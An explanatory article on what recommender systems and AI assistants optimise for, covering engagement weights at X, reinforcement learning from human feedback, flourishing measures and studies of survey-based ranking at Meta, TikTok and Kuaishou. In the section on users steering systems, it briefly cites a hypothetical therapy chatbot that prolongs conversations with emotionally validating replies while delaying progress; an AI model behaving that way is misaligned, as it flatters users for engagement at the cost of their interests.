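# Engagement, satisfaction or flourishing: what recommender systems and AI assistants should aim at

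## What are engagement, satisfaction and flourishing as targets?

Recommender systems are software that picks and orders the posts, videos or products each person sees, as in Facebook's feed or the rows of titles on a streaming service. AI assistants are conversational models, and agents built on them, that answer questions and carry out tasks for a user. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues for making human flourishing an explicit aim of AI development.

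Companies tune recommender systems and AI assistants to increase a chosen quantity, called the target. Nobody can directly observe how much good a video or an answer does someone, so in practice the target is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for whatever the company cares about. Targets fall into three families. Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent. Satisfaction is a person's own rating of an item, an answer or the product, usually given inside the product. Flourishing is how well a person's life goes overall, including relationships, meaning, health and character as well as good feeling.

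### How a recommender turns a target into a feed

Most large recommenders work in four steps:

1. Gather candidates. A fast, rough filter cuts the pool of available items, which can run to billions, down to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this person.
2. Predict reactions. For each candidate, a model estimates how likely the person is to click, like, share, comment, keep watching and so on.
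3. Combine the predictions into one number per item, the ranking score.
4. Show the items with the highest scores.

This is a simplified version of the design in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose contributors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify. That design also has a moderation pass at the start, which removes items that break the platform's rules. Often there is a re-ordering pass near the end too, which compares the top-ranked items with one another so that the feed does not fill up with versions of the same thing.

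The social network X publishes code for its feed, which makes the third step unusually easy to inspect. In notes to a May 2026 release, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that its model predicts, from liking a post to reporting it, and gives the rule for joining them:

ranking score = the sum, over all actions, of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

On 13 August 2026 X added the working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for a report. These weights multiply probabilities, not counts, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The chance that a given viewer will report a post is on average more than a thousand times lower than the chance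 of a like, so for a typical post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. The weights had changed by early December, when *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the code releases by a user called Mick, puts "not interested" at −55.72 and a like at 0.708.

The model estimates what a person will probably do, and the weights represent how much the company wants each of those actions. The company can change the weights without changing the model.

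Other recent systems work in much the same way. *DRanker* (2026) describes the ranker for the Disney+ homepage, which estimates an engagement score and the expected length of engagement for each title. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) combines several predicted scores using fixed weights, much as X does, and *E2E-GRec* (2025) gives click-through rate and dwell time (how long someone stays with an item) as typical aims of the ranking step. Nearly all of these measures are of behaviour. A designer who wants a recommender to aim at something else has to find a way to include it in the ranking score.

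### How ratings train an assistant

An assistant composes each answer afresh rather than sorting existing items, so it acquires its target during training. Once a model has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing, developers have it write several answers to the same request, and people rank those answers from best to worst. A second model learns from many such rankings to give higher scores to answers that people would probably prefer. These scores are the reward signal, and further training adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback; some later variants skip the scoring model and adjust the assistant on the rankings directly. Developers also use other methods, such as having a model criticise its own answers against written principles. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that the ranking method is not tied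 to any particular set of values. It strengthens whatever the raters preferred, which may not match a fuller notion of flourishing.

Recommenders therefore start mostly from engagement data, while an assistant trained this way starts from something close to satisfaction. But a recommender can also use survey answers, and a company can judge its assistant by how many messages people send or by retention, which is whether they come back, for example the next day.

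### A measure for each family

Minutes watched is a standard measure of engagement. The platform logs it for every viewer with no effort on the viewer's part, and the resulting abundance of data is a large practical advantage. Stray and colleagues estimate that behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers. They define engagement as behaviour that arises in ordinary use and that somebody thinks correlates with value to the user, the platform or another party. Companies have revised their judgement of which behaviour correlates best. Early recommenders often aimed at clicks, which rewarded catchy titles regardless of the content. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) recounts how companies including Yahoo and Facebook then introduced dwell time. Time spent can also be misleading. If older people read more slowly, for example,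 time on the page will overstate how much they liked the article.

To measure satisfaction, a company has to ask its users. Facebook has asked people whether individual posts were "worth their time", and YouTube asks viewers to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars. Only a small fraction of users see these questions, so platforms commonly use models to predict how everyone else would have answered. The equivalent for an assistant is a thumbs-up under an answer, or a choice between two answers side by side. But the people who rank answers for training are often hired raters judging replies to requests they did not make, so the company may be measuring the raters' satisfaction rather than the users'.

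Flourishing calls for questions about a life. The simplest is a single item on life satisfaction: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 (not satisfied at all) to 10 (completely satisfied). It is also the opening question of a longer measure by Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, whose paper *On the promotion of human flourishing* (2017) argued that research on wellbeing had fixed on outcomes that were too narrow, such as income or a single disease. VanderWeele defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", and measures it in five domains:

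- happiness and satisfaction with life
- health, both mental and physical
- meaning and purpose
- character and virtue
- close social relationships

*Our Flourishing Measures*, from the Human Flourishing Program, lists two questions for each domain, all answered on a 0-to-10 scale. For example, people rate their agreement with "I understand my purpose in life" and "I am content with my friendships and relationships". A longer version adds a sixth domain, financial and material stability, as a means of sustaining the other five. VanderWeele chose the original five because nearly everyone wants them and seeks each for its own sake.

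The overall score is an unweighted average of the domains, since there is no agreed way to weight them. *The Global Flourishing Study*, a large international survey that uses the measure, calls the make-up of such an index "somewhat arbitrary" because one could always include more, fewer or different items. Other scales do include different items, and *Flourishing in chronic disease care*, a review of the available scales, found no unified standard among them.

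*A cross-sectional analysis of male versus female flourishing* reports averages of 6.83 for life satisfaction and 7.31 for the ten-question index among 202,898 people in 22 countries. Of the six domains, people scored themselves highest on character, at 7.59, and lowest on financial stability, at 5.8. The character score may be inflated, because survey respondents tend to answer in ways that others would approve of. Scores also depend on how a question is worded. When the same people placed their present life on Cantril's ladder, an older question in which the top rung stands for the best possible life, the average was 6.42. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder* reports its result in its title, which suggests that anyone limited to one question would do better to ask about life satisfaction. But a single question can't show which part of a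 life has changed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Americans' scores fell much further for happiness, health and financial stability than for meaning, character or relationships.

### Satisfied with what?

A person can be satisfied with a video, with the app that served it, or with their life, and these judgments can easily differ. Someone might give every clip four stars, wish they had spent half as long on the app, and be quite content with their life.

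People rate an individual item soon after seeing it, and these ratings are convenient for ranking because the system can learn which items people rate highly. A rating of the whole product covers weeks or months of use and reflects things that no single item causes, such as sameness or the total time spent in the app. Stray and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a platform might show people a summary of their past month's recommendations and usage, give them time to reflect, and then ask how happy they were with it. Their answers would probably differ from their ratings of individual clips, since many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect.

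Satisfaction with life is even less directly tied to the product, because it also depends on work, family, health and money. Even a real improvement to a feed or an assistant may change the score very little, and a company would need an experiment to separate the product's effect from these other influences.

Researchers have not always distinguished between these concepts. Stray and colleagues found that studies of social media and wellbeing had measured self-esteem, life satisfaction, social capital and satisfaction with the product, among other things, which they say partly explains why the evidence conflicts. As a target, satisfaction means ratings of items, answers and products, while life satisfaction is part of flourishing.

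### Feeling good and living well

Psychologists distinguish hedonic wellbeing, which is pleasure and contentment, from eudaimonic wellbeing, which is living and functioning well. VanderWeele's question about how happy a person usually feels is hedonic, and the questions about purpose and character are eudaimonic. Critics often complain that eudaimonic scales carry their designers' values, because somebody has to decide what functioning well consists of. The eight-item Flourishing Scale, reproduced in *Psychometric properties of the Flourishing scale in Greek adult population*, includes the statements "I am a good person and live a good life" and "People respect me". A hermit with no interest in reputation would lose points on the statement about respect even if the hermit's life was going well. In *Human Flourishing*, VanderWeele openly takes the moral view that good character is what makes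 the other goods genuinely good, so a contented mafia boss is not truly flourishing. Most people will probably agree, but fewer may accept that being able to put off happiness now for more of it later, which is one of the two character items, is part of a good life for everybody. The Human Flourishing Program answers that any reasonable conception of flourishing would include the five domains. This seems a stronger defence of the domains than of the particular questions under them. Hedonic questions leave more of the standard to the respondent, although counting only feelings is also a judgement about what matters. The complaint about eudaimonic scales is more serious when a company builds one into a product, because the company can then be accused of imposing values on its users.

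### Three items in one feed

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of target can matter. Suppose a recommender is choosing among three items for the top of someone's feed. For each item, it has predicted how many minutes the person will spend on it and the chance that they would rate it worthwhile if asked.

| Item | Expected minutes | Chance of a "worthwhile" rating | Minutes × chance |
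|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage clip | 6 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| Tutorial | 4 | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| Friend's post | 2 | 0.70 | 1.4 |

Ranking by minutes puts the outrage clip first and the friend's post last. Ranking by the chance of a good rating reverses the order. Multiplying the two columns puts the tutorial first, and the product is roughly the expected number of worthwhile minutes, provided that watch time and ratings are independent. But a designer could combine the columns differently. For example, squaring the minutes before multiplying gives long viewing more weight and puts the clip narrowly ahead again, at 10.8 against 10.4 for the tutorial.

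The table has no column for flourishing. To add one, someone has to decide which goods count and how much. Suppose the builders count friendship and learning, and that the friend's post serves only friendship and the tutorial only learning, each to the same degree. Then the friend's post ranks above the tutorial if friendship has the larger weight, and below it if learning does. The order depends on who sets the weights, and the choice of questionnaire can determine some of them before anyone has discussed them. VanderWeele's index has a domain for close relationships and none for learning, whereas the Flourishing Scale has an item on being competent in the activities that are important to the person. Even the outrage clip could return to the top if the builders also gave weight to keeping up with public affairs and judged that the clip helped people do it.

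## Why does what people click on differ from what they value?

The outrage clip in that example gets the most minutes and the fewest good ratings, so anyone building the feed has to decide which measure to trust. Economists call what a person's behaviour suggests they want a revealed preference, and what the person says they want a stated preference. They have traditionally trusted behaviour more, for reasons that also apply to feeds and assistants.

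Behavioural data is hard to fake, as well as plentiful and effortless for users to supply. Someone who wants to pass for a lover of documentaries can tick a box in a survey, but they would have to sit through documentaries to leave the same impression in a viewing log. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that stated preferences may fail to predict what people do, and that people may adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking.

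Personalisation can also benefit people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a single bestseller list did, though some gained much more than others. Most critics of engagement ranking accept all this and want to keep using engagement data, but they object to inferring that someone wanted something because she watched it.

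### The bowl of chips

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely have refilled it. The host means well, and the platform's only goal in their model is likewise to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it measures happiness by consumption.

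The model splits the user into two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 is reflective. It looks ahead, allows for system 1's habits, and decides whether to visit the platform in the first place. The user meets items one at a time, like videos in a feed, and four quantities determine what happens:

- **v̄** is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 still wants more.
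- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- **p** is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then runs like this:

1. System 2 works out what a visit is likely to be worth, and stays away if the answer is negative.
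2. After each item, system 1 reacts first. If the item appealed to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without making any decision.
3. If the item did not appeal to system 1, system 2 takes over. It carries on if it still wants more, and leaves if it has had enough.

The trouble starts when system 2 has had enough. Further items are now worth nothing to it, and each one costs W, but the user can't leave until an item comes along that fails to grip system 1. A session therefore has a wanted part, which averages 1/(1 − q) items, and an unwanted part, which averages p/(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives:

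expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the user doesn't visit and both quantities are zero. The term in p lengthens sessions and lowers utility. When p = 0, a rise in q lengthens sessions and makes users better off, so engagement is a sensible target.

For example, let W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.8. System 2 then wants five items on average and gains a net value of 1 from each. Now suppose the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

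| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Sessions are longest at p = 5/6, where the user consumes ten items, twice as many as they wanted, and the visit is worth nothing to them. A platform that maximises session length would settle there. Past that point, the user quits altogether, so the company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

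Now suppose the platform had improved its content instead, keeping p at 0 and raising q to 0.875. Sessions would average eight items, as in the row for p = 0.75, but net utility would be 8 rather than 2. A platform that measured only session lengths could not tell the two cases apart.

Moreishness isn't always bad. A very funny video can appeal to both the impulsive and the reflective self, and if the value per item (v̄) rises along with moreishness (p), utility and engagement can grow together for a while before they diverge. The impulsive self isn't always the cause when they do. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most useful content in one other way, by holding people's interest for longer at a lower value per item. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

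A company can get some idea of whether people stay because they value the content or only on impulse by suggesting a break. People who still want more will mostly carry on, while those staying only on impulse will tend to leave. The company can also track how many people visit as well as how long they stay, since long sessions among a shrinking number of visitors suggest that people are staying on impulse.

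Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, came close to measuring the unwanted part of a session directly. They followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and collected surveys on 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people meant to spend and how long they did spend predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers put both into one statistical model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night and after people used productivity apps. These results fit the model well, but the gap is based on the user's own perception. Someone who already regrets a session may be more likely to say they meant to keep it short.

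Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that impulsive behaviour is easier to learn from than reflective behaviour. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person, so a system trained to predict behaviour will get better at predicting the emotional reactions than the considered ones. If both were equally easy to learn from, the bias towards impulsive behaviour might be modest.

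### Can users steer the system themselves?

People try to train their feeds by skipping things they would rather not see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the two-self model to ask when this works. System 2 controls whether the user opens an item, and system 1 controls how long they stay. Suppose a tempting kind of clip holds someone for ten minutes and a more rewarding kind holds them for five. If they always open both, a recommender that maximises engagement gains nothing by offering the rewarding kind. They have to skip the tempting kind more than half the time, while still opening the rewarding kind, before offering the rewarding kind produces more viewing time.

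Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the horizon they need can be long. Users with a shorter horizon are better off accepting what the system offers. A small deliberate signal, such as an extra click that brings the user no other benefit, makes the required horizon much shorter.

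The argument also applies to assistants, because the usual methods of training them on people's choices between answers assume that those choices reflect what people want. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going with emotionally validating replies while delaying real progress. Another is an engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot that charges for each call. A student using the same chatbot to learn may welcome a long conversation, so length alone doesn't show whether a conversation served the user.

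### What Twitter's ranking amplified

The models show how engagement and value could differ. Milli and colleagues tested whether they did on Twitter (now X) in a preregistered study in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. As a baseline, the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that each person followed. Without this baseline, an angry feed might just reflect a user's taste for angry accounts. Participants then saw the tweets from both sets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

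The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure a change relative to the ordinary spread of the scores. A difference of 0.1 SD is small.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
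| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking selected, but they liked the political tweets it selected less than the newest political tweets. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people would say they wanted.

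In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed was happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan and contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level.

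This complicates the idea that tribalism belongs to system 1, because people may favour their own political side even on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. The tilt towards one's own political side may also be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet, hostile content fell sharply and the extra exposure to the reader's own side disappeared. But they had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, while a platform could draw on many more civil posts from the other side. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

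In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at broader values, such as tradition, caring and openness to change. Among 715 American users, the values expressed by the accounts people followed correlated positively with their own stated values (0.30). The values that X’s ranking amplified correlated negatively with users’ stated values (−0.15), more strongly for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

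How closely engagement matched people's values depended heavily on the type of behaviour. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies the correlation was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues point out that the ranking code the company released in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so a fair part of the misalignment might come from how the company weighs different behaviours rather than from using behaviour at all. But the evidence on replies is thin, because the researchers had 961 engagement events from 149 people and replies are a small fraction of engagement.

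### Time that people would rather not spend

Besides using surveys, economists can find out whether people use a product more than they want to by offering them a way to limit their own use. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

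Some participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the following day, and the phone then blocked the app once the time ran out. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% used it, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over twelve weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. If behaviour in the moment showed what people want, they would have little reason to pay for limits, because they could simply close the app.

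For three weeks, a separate treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's. This is evidence of habit formation, meaning that use today increases use later. Habits aren't necessarily harmful, but they compound the effects of weak self-control.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. The participants had answered Facebook advertisements and were not representative of American adults, although reweighting the sample to match that population raised the estimate. The researchers also walked people through setting their limits, so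 an unexplained button in a settings menu would probably have less effect.

People would still choose two thirds of their use. The same paper estimates that the overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, and cites estimates that a single platform gives them between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay. Spending less time on the apps helped people only modestly. The bonus raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD, and the limits raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD.

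### Staying because everyone else does

Large estimates of benefit usually take everybody else's use as given. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this hides a cost, because a popular platform can make life worse for the people who are not on it. In an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, they asked how much money each would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and then how the answer changed if other students switched off too. The students had a reason to answer honestly, since the researchers could later make them a real offer at a randomly chosen price. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for people who used the platforms:

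| Who switches off for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The student, with others also asked to and some doing so | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| The student and all other participants at the university | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Students who would want $55 to give up TikTok while others kept it would pay $24 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would pay something for no one to have it. Among users who wished their platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

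This can happen without anyone lacking self-control. If all of a student's friends are on Instagram, joining them can be sensible, even if the student would prefer that none of them were there. Ratings of individual posts would not reveal the problem, because the student could honestly want to see every one of their friends' photos. The participants were students at American universities, and $6 suggests only a mild preference, but the result for TikTok is large enough to cast doubt on the usual assumption that people benefit from what they use heavily.

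### Is the survey answer any better?

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. This assumption gives no value to any pleasure system 1 takes in an item. In the row of the worked example where p = 0.75, the three unwanted items lower the visit's value by 3. If each of them also gave a moment's pleasure worth 1, the visit would be worth 5, the same as with no moreishness. Someone who thinks idle enjoyment is part of a good life could accept the whole model and still object to how it calculates the value of a visit.

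Stated preferences have biases too, including social desirability, the pull towards approved answers that may also inflate people's ratings of their own character. Few people want to tell a researcher that they enjoy watching strangers fight. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this bias by asking people to put together a news feed for an invented person instead of themselves. That removes some of the pressure to look good, but people may well make more high-minded choices for a stranger than for themselves. The Twitter audit is somewhat reassuring, because its participants readily asked for tweets that agreed with them and kept the ones attacking their opponents, which people trying to impress a researcher would be unlikely to do.

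People can also mislead themselves. A person who asks for more long reports on climate policy may be describing who they would like to be, and might not read the reports when they appear in the feed. Even sincere predictions about future use can be wrong. In their original paper on the time-limit experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form.

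People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% said yes, but 60% put a negative value on the platform when they priced a four-week shutdown on their campus. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57% against 46%. The two methods measure somewhat different things, and individuals' answers to them were highly correlated, but a company that relied on only one could easily misjudge how many of its users were unhappy.

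A gap between what people click on and what they say they value doesn't show which is wrong. The evidence from time limits and priced choices is harder to dismiss as talk, because people gave up access or put money at stake, and they kept using the limits after trying them. But these choices are also revealed preferences. Someone who scrolls until midnight and sets a limit the next morning has acted on two conflicting wishes, and it takes a further judgement to say that the later wish should win. Most people would probably favour the later wish when they set the limit themselves and can remove it. That judgement is harder to make about a single video, because nobody sets a limit or names a price for one.

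## How does a survey answer come to steer a ranking?

People won't name a price for every video in a feed, but some will answer a quick question about one. A company that wants satisfaction to affect its ranking has to stretch those few answers over billions of views. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Show a short question to a random sample of viewers.
2. Correct for differences between the people who answer and the people who don't.
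3. Train a model to predict how anyone would have answered about any item.
4. Add the prediction to the ranking score.
5. Test the new ranking on live traffic against the old one.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven platforms at an industry workshop already had models of this sort. In 2026 Meta published accounts of two such models, both for short videos.

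### Asking a few people

Survey answers are scarce. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows its survey question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Showing the question more often would produce more answers but interrupt more people.

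Surveys have the advantage that the company chooses whom to ask. A small group of very active users produces most of the likes and comments on a typical platform, so engagement data mostly describes them. Surveying a random sample of views avoids this problem, though differences in who responds can still skew the results.

Small choices about when to ask can bias the sample. Kuaishou waits until someone has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it, so that answers reflect real viewing. But people who swipe away at once never see the question, and they may be the least satisfied viewers. In one of the two 2026 projects, Meta's researchers surveyed people at random, whether or not they had skipped the video.

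A survey's wording also affects the answers. Participants in the workshop said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good videos from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms also get different answers when they ask users whether a post makes them angry than when they ask whether it would make people angry.

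In January 2026, Meta described how it surveys viewers of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. In a random share of viewing sessions each day, it asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Meta uses the answers to train what it calls the User True Interest Survey model. Its research found that people judge a match by more than the topic, including a video's audio, mood and production style.

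### Correcting for who answers

Suppose a platform shows a survey question to 1,000 keen users and 1,000 occasional ones. Of the keen users, 100 answer and 80 of them are satisfied. Of the occasional users, 20 answer and 10 of them are satisfied. The raw result is 90 satisfied answers out of 120, or 75%. But each keen respondent stands for 10 people who saw the question, and each occasional respondent for 50. Weighting the answers accordingly gives (80 × 10 + 10 × 50) ÷ 2,000, or 65%.

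This method is called inverse propensity weighting, because each answer's weight is one divided by the probability that such a person would respond. Platforms estimate that probability with another model. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes TikTok's version, in which one of the most useful inputs is how many surveys the person has answered before. Weighting improved the predictions, most of all for the quarter of people least likely to answer. For them, the chance that the model would rank a randomly chosen disliked video as more likely to be disliked than another video rose from 0.71 to 0.855.

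However, TikTok could only check this against people who eventually answered. Weighting also can't correct for causes of response that the platform hasn't recorded. *PUID* (2026), which proposes a method for handling such hidden causes, notes that people are more likely to rate items they enjoy. If some of the occasional users in the example answered because the video had delighted them, the 50% satisfaction rate for occasional users is too high, and giving their answers more weight makes the error worse. Weighting also magnifies careless answers, since one random tap by an occasional user counts as much as five by keen users. Yu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet handle random answering.

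### Predicting everyone else's answer

Meta's model for Reels takes the main ranking model's predictions of what a person will do, along with other information about the person and the video, and learns which combinations tend to go with a good survey answer. So the survey mostly changes what the system infers from behaviour. For example, the model might learn that a long watch is a more reliable sign of interest for some kinds of video than for others.

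Meta had previously used rules of thumb to decide which videos matched someone's interests. In the surveys, people confirmed only 48.3% of those matches. The new model raised this share, called precision, to 63.2%, although more than a third of its matches are still wrong. It also found 66.1% of the videos that people did consider a match, up from 45.4%.

Other platforms also find individual answers hard to predict. One told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for around 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can still be useful across billions of views, because small errors in both directions partly cancel out. But any one person's feed may fit their answers only loosely.

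Survey answers may also have almost no effect on training. If one network learns from both clicks and survey answers, billions of clicks will change its settings far more than a few thousand answers will. Kuaishou's engineers therefore gave the answers a small set of settings of their own, which behavioural data can't change. A further training step then moves the main ranking model towards the order that people's answers imply.

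### From a prediction to a place in the feed

TikTok's method of using the predictions is the simplest. It adds them to the ranking score as further weighted terms, alongside those for likes and follows. The second of Meta's two accounts describes a more cautious method. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They trained a model on the answers, counting "likely" and "very likely" as positive, "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative, and leaving out the neutral ones. The ranking then uses the predicted probability of a positive answer, p̂, as follows:

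final score = base score + boost + demotion

boost = α if p̂ is above 0.76, and otherwise 0

demotion = −β × (0.38 − p̂) if p̂ is below 0.38, and otherwise 0

Engineers can tune α and β to make the adjustments larger or smaller. Suppose α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, and an outrage clip has a base score of 0.60, just ahead of a tutorial on 0.58 that gets no adjustment. If p̂ for the clip is 0.30, the demotion is 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.30) = 0.04. The clip's score falls to 0.56 and the tutorial overtakes it. If p̂ were 0.50, the clip would keep its score of 0.60, and if p̂ were 0.80, its score would rise to 0.65.

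Bakhshi and colleagues chose the thresholds based on how often the predictions were right. Above 0.76, about 80% of the positive predictions are correct. Below 0.38, they aimed for only 60% of the negative predictions to be correct, so around two in five demotions may be mistakes. The formula limits the harm from these mistakes by increasing the demotion gradually from zero, so a video just under the threshold loses almost nothing. Videos between the two thresholds keep their base score.

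In both of Meta's systems, the survey prediction adjusts a ranking based mainly on behaviour. Meta says a video gets a "modest boost" on Reels when its predicted interest is high. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, gives a partial list of the feed's significant predictions. All ten on the list are predictions of behaviour, such as how long someone will watch a reel and whether they will like or hide it.

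### What changed for users

Meta tested the interest model on more than 10 million people. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%, while total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta reports that retention improved too, but gives no figure.

The return question had much smaller effects in its 14-day test:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
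|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Bakhshi and colleagues label these changes as percentages in one place and as percentage points in another. Percentages seem more likely, since sessions per user is a count. If so, the new ranking added about three sessions for every 10,000, though the true figure could be from less than one to nearly six. The falls in complaints are better established and more interesting, because they suggest that the system did remove some videos that people disliked. But the published results include only the statistically significant changes, so the full results may have been more mixed.

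In Kuaishou's seven-day test, satisfied answers also rose, by 0.93% and 0.53% in the two parts of the app where the company tried its model, while time in the app rose by 0.40% and 0.34%. These companies all pleased people slightly more while keeping their attention, which is good evidence that satisfaction and engagement can rise together. It is hard to infer from these results how often that happens, because companies have little reason to launch or publish a paper about a ranking that pleases people but loses their attention.

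### Choosing the question by who comes back

Before building their system, Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions on the same video feed. They asked each question to a separate sample of people across 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For each question, they tested whether the answer helped a model predict if the person would watch videos again the next day. The model already used data on the person's activity on the day of the survey and over the previous 28 days.

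| Answer added to the model | Responses | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, people with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likelihood of returning for "more posts like this" | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
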